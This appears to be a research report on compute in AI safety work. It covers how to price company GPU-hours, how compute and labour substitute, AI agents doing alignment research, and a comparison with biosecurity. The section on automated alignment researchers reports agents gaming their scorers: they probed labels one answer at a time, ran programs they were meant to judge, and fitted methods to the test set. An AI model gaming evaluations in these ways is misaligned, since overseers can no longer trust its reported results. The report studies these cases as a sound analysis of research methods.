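If the small supervisor scores 60 percent, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 90 percent, and GPT-4 trained on the supervisor's flawed labels scores 75 percent, then training on the flawed labels recovers 15 points of the 30-point gap, a share of half. A share of zero would mean GPT-4 did no better than its supervisor.

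On standard language tasks, GPT-4 did better than its supervisor. When the team rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where the supervisor disagreed, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5 and recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, where plain fine-tuning recovered only around 10 percent. Of the tasks tested, that one is closest to how companies align chatbots, so the experiment was at best partly encouraging.

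The experiment in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" needed a strong student model, because two small models differ too little in ability to imitate the gap between a person and a much more capable system. But fine-tuning GPT-4 takes far less compute than training it from scratch, which OpenAI had already done. Outsiders lacked permission to fine-tune GPT-4, and only OpenAI could give it. An estimate of the project's compute would therefore miss much of what the project depended on, including access to GPT-4.

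### Evaluation, theory and policy

Running a model to test it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, a test of 1,000 questions with 500-token answers takes about four minutes on one H100. Testing the same model as an agent on 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 5 million tokens per attempt, takes about 1,400 hours on the same chip. The actual time is probably several times longer, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models. As AI systems take on longer tasks, evaluators need more compute even if they run the same number of tests.

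Evaluators also need compute to check their own tools. Gao and colleagues, a team at OpenAI studying the company's own model, wanted to know whether their explanations of features were accurate. The existing method used GPT-4 to simulate how each feature would behave, and they found that part of this took an extremely large amount of compute. Even inside OpenAI they had to limit how much they ran the model, so for an initial exploration they used a method that needed much less compute but could express only simple patterns of words.

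Theoretical work on alignment (such as proofs about how an ideal agent would behave) and most policy research use hardly any compute. Governance, policy and advocacy account for nearly half the staff counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and most of those people could do their jobs without safety compute. Theoretical work would use more compute if AI systems did much of it.

### Chips, access and engineering

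Part of the compute shortage in safety research is a shortage of model access and engineering. A donor can buy chips for an outside group, but money alone doesn't give the group a company's unreleased model. Templeton and colleagues withheld even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons. Repeating their work on the same model would require its activations, which only Anthropic could provide. Gao and colleagues released their code and some autoencoders for GPT-2, but for GPT-4 they released a tool for viewing the features, so outsiders could look at the findings but could not rerun the experiment.

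Engineering skill is easier to hire, though few people can run experiments on thousands of chips, and companies pay them well. Anthropic credits its success with Claude 3 Sonnet partly to skills its staff gained by training large models. Lieberum and colleagues had to build a system of shared servers because training one autoencoder on the mid-sized Gemma model required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk.

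Good engineering can also replace chips. About 65 percent of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning that they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features. Gao and colleagues changed how they set up and trained their autoencoders, and in one with 16 million features, only 7 percent were dead. That left about 15 million working features, more than Anthropic had, from an autoencoder about half the size. The two teams studied different models, so the comparison is rough, but a donor who counted only GPU-hours would miss this kind of improvement.

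### What outside researchers have

University researchers mostly rely on their own servers, shared clusters and public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. These machines suit fine-tuning and work on open models, but researchers share the clusters and supercomputers with other fields and often have to wait. AI companies also give some researchers credits to use their models over the internet. These credits buy a model's answers, which are useful for evaluation, but they don't normally include access to its activations or weights, so they are of little use for interpretability.

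On 14 October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia will fund $50 million of access a year through partner cloud companies in Britain. Most of it is for the wider British research community, but some will support Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London.

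If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $50 million pays for 20 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips continuously for a year. That is a lot for universities, and $50 million is about a quarter of the earlier $189 million tally for the whole field. But 2,300 chips is less than a twentieth of the 51,000 H100-equivalents in the example of a large company.

The pledge could be worth well below $50 million a year to safety research. Nvidia set the valuation itself, and when it announced the pledge it had not yet agreed on the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms. The programme includes research that uses Nvidia's own security software. Some of the named laboratories' work may not count as safety research under the purpose rule either, since BOLD is developing ways for AI systems to learn and adapt, and SOFAIR is exploring new open-source designs for AI. The pledge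 supplies only chips, so a British group that wants to study an unreleased model will still need a company's permission.

### Whether small or open models are enough

Some researchers might reasonably say that they don't need large amounts of compute, because they can learn what matters from small models or from larger ones that anyone can download. A good deal of published work supports them. *SplInterp* (2025) includes 3- to 7-minute experiments on training methods for autoencoders. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) studies one layer of the smallest Gemma 2 model, using at most an eighth of the training data that Lieberum and colleagues used for any of their autoencoders.

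| Work | Model | Features per autoencoder | Activations used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SplInterp* | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 4,096 | Up to 10,000 |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 16,000 to 524,000 | Up to 500 million |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion |
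| Gao and colleagues (largest run) | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion |

Researchers can also use tools that someone else has paid for. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2*, a free online demonstration, lets anyone explore safety-relevant features in the largest Gemma 3 model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders that Google DeepMind and others had already released. It uses at most 150,000 activations for each autoencoder, whereas training them took billions.

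The history of sparse autoencoders also suggests that small models are useful for this research. In October 2023 Anthropic reported that the method worked on a toy model with one layer. Eight months later it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, though many people had doubted that it would. Anthropic had first tuned its methods on runs that used less compute. Results improved regularly with compute, and Anthropic used that trend to predict what larger runs would need.

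The method carried over from the toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet, but its findings carried over much less. Anthropic describes the toy model's features, such as upper-case text and surnames in citations, as rather superficial. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the team found features for deception, secrecy and flattery. Researchers could not have learned how a model represents deception from the toy model, and no one could know that the method would carry over until a company had paid for the larger run.

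Tests on small models can also underestimate how much compute a method will need on larger ones. Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family. The larger models needed more features to reach the same accuracy, and adding features improved accuracy more slowly.

Google DeepMind makes the stronger claim that some behaviours appear only in larger models. Its example is a model with 27 billion parameters that helped discover a possible new way to treat cancer. This is a reason to study models with 27 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, but it doesn't show that researchers need a company's best model. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on a single H100, and anyone can download one, such as the largest version of Gemma 3.

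It also matters how far open models lag behind the best closed ones, and interpretability tools lag further than the models do. The largest model that Lieberum and colleagues covered in August 2024 had 27 billion parameters, and so did the largest in *Gemma Scope 2* sixteen months later. Coverage of the largest model grew from three layers to all of them, but the newer release includes the most demanding tools, which trace a computation across many layers, only for models with up to 1 billion parameters. In October 2026 researchers were still testing new methods on a Gemma 2 model from 2024. Even if an open model matched the best closed one, outsiders would need time and a great deal of compute to build equivalent tools for it.

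For many questions, researchers lose little by using models a year or two behind the newest ones. They can test whether a probe detects lies, or whether a training method makes a model hide its reasoning, on any model capable enough to lie or to reason. The lag matters when the behaviour is new. For example, nobody could have used a small open model from 2024 to find out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

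The objection therefore holds for most projects, since most safety researchers can do useful work with a few chips and an open model. But a small number of projects, such as covering every layer of a large model or testing a new agent on long tasks, account for most of the demand for compute, and outsiders often depend on their results. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* needed little compute partly because Google DeepMind had already trained the autoencoders and released them for free.

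## Converting compute into money and research labour

Google DeepMind charged nothing for its autoencoders, although training them took a lot of compute and some outside researchers would probably have paid for them. The chips that a company lends its own safety team have no price either, so an analyst who wants to compare them with grants and salaries has to choose one. The highest reasonable price is more than five times the lowest. Even with a price chosen, a dollar of compute and a dollar of salary are not interchangeable, because most experiments need both chips and people, and because AI systems can now do some of the people's work.

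### Four prices for the same GPU-hour

A company's own cost for an hour of chip time is usually the rent it pays a cloud provider. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet averaged about 1 million over the year, OpenAI paid roughly $1.80 an hour for each H100-equivalent ($16 billion ÷ 1 million ÷ 8,760 hours).

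The market rental price is what anyone else would pay for the same chip today. It is usually higher than what large companies pay, because they get better terms by signing long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's amended prospectus, that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute rented at short notice. Anthropic stated that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. That is at most about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, and less if the chips at the second site are included.

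The opportunity cost of an hour of computing is what the company could have earned by using it for something else, such as serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.29 billion and its cost of serving customers at $2.38 billion, or $6.84 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 percent of revenue, which leaves around $5.50. If a safety team's chips could earn the same, each hour that cost Anthropic $2 would mean about $11 in lost income.

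For chips that would otherwise serve customers, $11 is probably near the upper limit. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it could sell the use of extra chips, though perhaps to customers who pay less than average. The company can also rent replacements. If a replacement rents for $4 an hour, lending a chip to a safety team costs the company $4 an hour, however much revenue that chip might have earned. Lost revenue is the right measure only when there are no more chips to rent.

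The company could instead use the hour to finish its next model sooner. If safety takes 6 percent of R&D compute, moving all of it to capabilities would raise capabilities compute by 6.4 percent (6 divided by 94). A company whose compute grows fourfold a year gains that much in about 16 days, so giving up safety research would bring the next model forward by roughly two weeks if compute were the only constraint. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports Anthropic's general warning to investors that it may be unable to train competitive models or serve customers adequately if it fails to direct compute effectively across its workloads.

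Finally, an outside group might pay for equal access, meaning the chips together with the unreleased models and internal tools that company researchers run on them. It might pay more than the market rate for the chips, because no cloud provider offers access to the activations of an unreleased model. A small group might pay far less, though, because ten people would leave most of 5,000 chips idle. Companies don't normally sell this kind of access, so it has no market price.

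| Price | Question it is suited to | Rough figure for one H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Own cost | How much does the company spend on safety? | $1.80 to $2 |
| Market rental price | What would a donor have to pay for the same chips? | $2.50, and more at short notice |
| Opportunity cost | How much does the company give up? | Up to about $11 |
| What an outside group would pay | How much donor money does the compute replace? | Unknown, and lower for each extra chip |

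An estimate of neglectedness should ideally value the company's compute at what outside groups would pay for it, since a donor wants to know how much of the field's need the company has already met. The best available substitute is the rental price, reduced for chips that the company's safety team can't use well.

Opportunity cost is a poor measure of how much safety research a company's compute supports. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Leaving chips with its safety researchers therefore became much more expensive for the company, but the chips ran no more experiments than before. A high opportunity cost does suggest that the allocation is insecure, because other teams have a stronger case for taking the chips back.

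### From an invented total to company accounts

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on R&D compute and gives 6 percent of that compute to safety, which was Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026. Safety then gets $600 million of compute a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, this pays for 300 million GPU-hours, or about 34,000 H100s running all year.

Renting the same chips at $2.50 an hour would cost $750 million. If all of them could have served customers at Anthropic's average, the company gave up $3.3 billion. Outside groups might value the same computing time at much less than any of these sums. If they had enough staff to use 60 million of the hours well, and would pay $4 for each of those but only $0.50 for each of the rest, the whole allocation would be worth $360 million to them.

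Actual totals for compute spending are available for two companies. OpenAI spent $16 billion on all its cloud compute in 2025. If half went to R&D and safety got between 1 and 6 percent of that half, OpenAI's safety compute cost between $80 million and $480 million. Epoch AI reports that Greg Brockman testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Under the same assumptions, safety compute would cost between $250 million and $1.5 billion that year.

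Anthropic's accounts are more detailed. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Six percent of that is $356 million in six months.

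Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times those of a year earlier. The company has $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The table assumes that two-thirds of that sum will go to R&D, as in the first half of 2026.

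| Company and period | All compute | R&D compute | Assumed safety share | Safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | $8 billion | 1–6% | $80–480 million |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | $25 billion | 1–6% | $250 million–$1.5 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $5.93 billion | 6% | $356 million |
| Anthropic, year to September 2027 (committed) | $70.7 billion | $47 billion | 6% | $2.8 billion |

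If Anthropic's spending in the second half of 2026 only matched the first, the two companies' safety compute for the year would be about $1 billion to $2.2 billion at their own cost. Anthropic's true figure must be higher, since it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute alone in the third quarter. The range also leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, as well as whatever OpenAI moved from training to safety in August.

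In these estimates, OpenAI's safety share is a guess. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it splits its compute, so Tom's Hardware calculated the R&D part by subtraction, and that part includes use of Claude by staff who do no research. The infrastructure bill may also cover more than chips. Together these problems might lower the estimate for Anthropic by a third, but they are very unlikely to lower it by a factor of ten.

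At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic's safety compute cost about $710 million a year, or $6 million for each of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found. If the true number of staff is three times as high, it is still $2 million each. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* allowed about $130,000 per person, though that figure dates from when the company was much smaller.

### Why compute and salaries do not simply add

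The sum of the $710 million and the pay of Anthropic's safety staff would be a correct figure for its safety spending. But it would measure how much research the money supports only if the last dollar spent on chips produced as much research as the last dollar spent on people.

A team that controlled its own budget would shift money between chips and researchers until neither was a better use of it. If another $500,000 of chips would help more than another researcher, the team would buy the chips. But company safety teams usually can't trade one for the other. OpenAI's Superalignment team got its chips through a quarterly allocation, and a team with spare GPU-hours can't normally sell them to pay for a new colleague. One team may therefore have so many chips that the last million dollars' worth adds almost nothing, while another has so few that a further million dollars' worth would help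 more than two new researchers.

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a common one for AI research, which has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is the effective amount of research effort;
- K is research compute;
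- L is research labour;
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute;
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a team that keeps its costs as low as possible will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent.

When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so a team can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits the research. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

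Suppose a team of 20 researchers has 2,000 chips. If each researcher counts as one unit of labour (L) and every 100 chips as one unit of compute (K), then L and K are both 20. With equal weights, research effort is also 20 for any value of σ. If the company then gives the team ten times as many chips, K rises to 200.

If chips and researchers replace each other perfectly, σ is infinite and ρ is 1. Research effort becomes 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20, or 110, which is 5.5 times as much as before. If the team must use chips and researchers in fixed proportions, σ is 0 and research effort equals the smaller of K and L, which is still 20. The 18,000 new chips then add no research, even though an analyst using rental prices would count them as nearly $400 million a year.

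Donors more often pay for researchers than for chips, and σ also determines whether company compute makes the next researcher more or less valuable. Suppose benefits grow with the logarithm of research effort, which is the assumption behind the 1/R rule. Differentiating log F with respect to L shows that the value of another researcher is proportional to s/L, where

s = (1 − γ)L^ρ / [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]

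is labour's share of the total in the brackets. More compute reduces s if σ is above 1 and increases it if σ is below 1. The table shows the effect of giving the same team ten times as many chips.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort, compared with before | Value of the next researcher, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
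| 1 | 3.2 times | No change |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 0.4 times |
| Infinite | 5.5 times | 0.2 times |

Adding up dollars spent on compute and labour and applying the 1/R rule assumes that chips and researchers are perfect substitutes. If the elasticity of substitution is low, the conclusion reverses, and a company that gives its safety team more chips makes additional researchers there more valuable. This helps only researchers who can use the chips. Someone at a nonprofit without access gets no such benefit and still works in a field where others have done more of the easy research.

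### Why the published estimates conflict

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their reasoning is that companies choose how many people to hire and how much compute to rent, and that these choices reveal how easily one can replace the other. Assuming that each company minimised its costs, they get

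ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimate σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

A company may have to test a new method at nearly full size to know whether it will work on its best model, and the best models keep getting bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore also try replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They calculate this number by dividing the company's research compute by its training compute and multiplying by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. With this measure, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model,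 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research uses compute and labour in fixed proportions.

The models conflict because they use different prices for compute. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. One model uses the price of raw compute, which fell a lot relative to wages. If compute was getting cheaper and still took a larger share of spending, companies must have been using it to replace labour. The other model uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because experiments grew faster than chip prices fell. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on compute because it got more expensive and they couldn't easily do without it.

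The estimate near zero is less reliable than its statistics make it look. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year. It also puts the same training-compute estimates on both sides of the equation, which pushes σ towards zero and makes the fit look almost perfect. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

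The high estimate is not very robust either. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. The paper describes the results of all its checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 while the high estimate is above it, and neither 1.49 nor 0.89 is clearly different from 1. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

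*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a σ of 1 for research across the whole economy and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because about 70 percent of American R&D spending goes on labour. With those numbers, increasing every other input tenfold would about double research effort (10^0.3 ≈ 2).

AI companies use far more capital per researcher. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, and would have recorded another $2.9 billion for past service if it had gone public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. It had about 5,300 employees in September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If their cash pay averages $300,000 a year, labour makes up between a third and a half of the combined cost of all staff and R&D compute. At a σ of 1, ten times as much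 compute would then multiply research effort by 3 to 5.

None of these estimates is for safety research. Most safety projects can use small or open models, so for them raw compute seems the better measure and some substitution is likely. Researchers can make up for having few chips by choosing experiments more carefully, or use many chips to run a broad search instead of thinking hard about which experiment to try. Covering every layer of a company's largest model is closer to the near-frontier case, because extra staff can't make up for missing chips. Substitution is also easier over longer periods. A company can reorganise its research around cheap compute over ten years, but a team of 20 that suddenly gets ten times as many chips can't use them all within a week. A reasonable working assumption for a safety team is a σ somewhat below 1 over a few months and around 1 or higher over several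 years, though nobody has measured it.

### Compute that does the researchers' work

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did none of the research labour in their data, which they consider very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. By 2026 the assumption was out of date. That April, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on the Superalignment team's 2023 problem of having a weak model supervise a strong one. Leike, the team's former co-leader, was a co-author.

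In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. As in the 2023 study, a method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered, from 0 to 1.

In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with an isolated workspace, the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and a different, loosely worded direction to explore. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, posted their findings to a shared forum and sent predictions to a server for scoring. They reached 0.97 within five days and 800 cumulative hours of work.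 The reported cost was about $18,000 for tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day for seven days, they spent 112 hours in total. At $300 an hour, or roughly $600,000 a year, their work cost about $34,000. By this estimate, the agents recovered four times as much of the gap for about half the money.

But the comparison favours the agents. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started from the researchers' code. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues concede that this made the test set more like a practice set. On other tasks in the project, agents cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching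 the score. On a coding task, some ran the programs they were supposed to be judging.

Results on new data are a better guide to what the agents achieved. The team tested the agents' best method on two datasets that the agents had not used to develop it, allowing changes only to its settings. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 454* that the method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

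The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The team tested only this method, which had scored 0.78 on the small models and was not the agents' best, and suspects that it applied the method badly. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* therefore overstates the finding a little when it reports that the results vanished in production. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that the agents' discoveries help with the models Anthropic sells.

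People also did more of the work than the headline suggests. They chose a problem that a computer could score, built the datasets, removed obvious ways to cheat and assigned the agents different research directions. In a comparison run without assigned directions, nine agents soon converged on a few ideas, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. Most alignment problems have no automatic score, and Wen and colleagues think designing good automatic scores is now the main bottleneck in alignment research.

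### How agents change the conversion

Whitfill and Wu's model has a simple way to include AI labour. Research labour becomes

L = H + AK_inf/c,

where H is the number of people, K_inf is the compute used to run AI researchers, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the starting level of efficiency. The same chips can now count as compute when they run an experiment and as labour when they run the agent that designed it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly treats experimental compute and inference compute as separate inputs, either of which can become a bottleneck.

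At $22 an hour, the $600 million in the earlier example would buy 27 million hours of agents' work, or about 13,600 working years of 2,000 hours. Counting these as 13,600 additional researchers would greatly overstate the labour added to a field that had about 600 full-time technical staff in 2025. In the experiment, agents working 800 hours competed with humans working 112 hours. If seven agent-hours are worth one human hour, the total falls to about 1,900 working years, and that rate applies at best to problems that can be scored automatically.

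The $22 cost of an agent-hour also depends on the small size of the models the agents trained. Suppose half of it paid for tokens and half for training. If the agents had needed to experiment on a model with 400 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, training would have cost about 100 times as much, and an agent-hour would have cost around $1,110. The $600 million would then buy only about 270 working years. Agents make labour cheap but do little to reduce the cost of experiments, so research on large models becomes more dependent on chips.

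People can also become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. If a fifth of the work needs a person and the tasks go together in fixed proportions, agents can make each person at most five times as productive, however many GPU-hours they use. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute, while people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. It polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

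An analyst should therefore split a safety team's compute between running agents and running experiments, and convert only the first part into labour. The conversion rate should also be dated, because the cost of a task changes between models. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says a task costs about 40 percent less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. At that price, the same token budget buys about 1.7 times as much work. A company could add a good deal of research labour over a year without raising its spending on safety compute, and counts of dollars or staff would not show the increase.

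Outside groups can buy this labour too. Wen and colleagues released their code and datasets, and anyone with $18,000 could attempt something similar. But outsiders pay the list price for tokens, while Anthropic pays only the cost of running the model. In early 2026, Anthropic's customers paid on average almost seven times what it cost to serve them. A dollar of Anthropic's own compute can therefore buy as much of Claude's labour as several dollars from a donor.

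## Why compute access matters more in AI than in biosecurity or nuclear work

Donors who fund AI safety often weigh it against two other fields. Biosecurity is work to prevent and contain pandemics, whether they start naturally, by accident or on purpose. Nuclear risk work tries to make nuclear war less likely and to keep more countries from getting the weapons. If an estimate for AI safety includes company compute, a fair comparison depends on whether the other fields also have a large resource that grant totals leave out. Someone who thinks AI safety is unusual in this respect could argue from four premises:

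- Frontier AI models are themselves products of very large amounts of compute.
- Key safety experiments run on the same chips that companies use to build those models.
- The companies creating the risk own most of the relevant chips and models.
- In biosecurity and nuclear risk work, the scarce input is something other than compute.

If all four are true, an estimate in dollars and staff misses something in AI safety that it doesn't miss elsewhere.

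### How far the premises hold for AI

Frontier models take enormous amounts of compute to build. A finished model isn't expensive to study, because it runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, but outsiders can't make their own. A virologist with one vial of a virus can grow more of it, but a safety researcher who can't get access to a company's newest model would probably have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a similar one.

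The premise about experiments is true only for the minority of safety projects that need large numbers of chips. Those projects compete directly with product development, because the same machines could train the next model.

The premise about ownership needs the most correction, because it is strong for models but weak for chips. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the organisation that ranks the world's supercomputers as saying that five large American data-centre operators owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from operators of this kind. A donor can rent chips too, but not an unreleased model.

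### What biosecurity is short of

Researchers who work with live Ebola or Nipah virus normally need a biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) laboratory, the highest level of containment. The world had 51 of these labs in 27 countries in 2023, according to Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023). King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023) reports that the total, including labs planned or under construction, rose from 59 to 69 in two years.

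The mapping project Global BioLabs (2023) found that over 60 percent of BSL-4 laboratories are government-run public health institutions. A donor can rent a thousand GPUs for a week with little more than a contract and a payment, but to run an experiment in a BSL-4 laboratory, they need the host's consent, the regulator's approval and staff with long specialist training.

One level down, BSL-3 laboratories handle pathogens such as tuberculosis and are about as hard to count from outside as company compute. No comprehensive list of them exists, so *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, located them through their scientists' papers. Their funding is also scattered. A US National Academies table lists the World Bank as the funder of a BSL-3 laboratory at the Ethiopian Public Health Institute, with $49 million in 2015, although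 that sum may have paid for more than the laboratory. A tally of philanthropic grants to biosecurity would leave out this funding.

Access to pathogen samples depends even less on money. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have international permission to keep live smallpox virus. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Vaccine researchers elsewhere then lacked the current strain, and more funding would not have given them access to it.

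Most of biosecurity's other needs can be bought, but they take years to supply. A vaccine factory can help in the first months of an outbreak only if it has already been built, staffed and licensed. Stockpiles of masks, antiviral drugs and vaccines expire, so governments have to keep buying them. Surveillance needs sequencing machines, a steady supply of chemicals for them, and agreements with the airports and sewage plants that provide the samples.

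### How much compute biosecurity uses

Biology also uses AI, and the compute used to train its models is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. The true rate could be anywhere from 2-fold to 6-fold. For more specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, it estimates growth of about 2.2-fold a year.

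Biological AI models still use little compute by the standards of AI companies. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models, whose known training runs range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. The largest runs cost in the high millions of dollars and are about a hundred times smaller than those for frontier AI. At the chip speeds assumed earlier for GPT-3, the 51,000 H100-equivalents that a company the size of OpenAI might give to safety could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 14 to 28 hours. Anthropic's estimated $356 million of safety compute for the first half of 2026 would pay for about 35 such runs, even at $10 million each.

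If the largest biological models grow 3.7-fold a year, they would take about three and a half years to reach the size of today's frontier training runs. But the frontier is also advancing, and OpenAI's total compute recently grew about fourfold a year, so the gap may not close.

More chips would probably help biology less anyway. Epoch AI writes that compute "does not appear to be the primary bottleneck" and that data availability and quality limit progress more. It adds that compute may matter even less for the abilities someone could misuse. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large general models of biology on specific tasks. Large amounts of compute have therefore not yet produced the kind of general advantage in biology that they have in language.

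Laboratory testing is another limit. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used its model Evo 2 to design new versions of a small virus that infects bacteria. Of the 285 designs tested, 16 multiplied and stopped the target bacteria from growing, according to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2* progress report. With ten times as many chips, the model could have produced ten times as many designs, but researchers would still have had to make each one and test it on bacteria.

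Most of the compute used for AI in biology isn't for biosecurity. Nearly half of the models in Epoch AI's database design proteins or small molecules, work that mainly serves medicine and basic research. Only about 3 percent of all the models have a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities. Under the purpose rule, which classifies work by its main aim, an analyst would count only a small part of this compute as biosecurity.

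Metagenomic surveillance, which is more clearly biosecurity, involves sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, usually wastewater, to find pathogens nobody was looking for. Computers compare hundreds of millions of short sequences with those of known organisms and flag any that are spreading unusually fast. Ordinary processors can do most of this, so collecting, preparing and sequencing the samples usually costs much more than the computing. Computing will take a larger share of the budget as sequencing gets cheaper, but even a national network would probably not need anything like a frontier company's chips.

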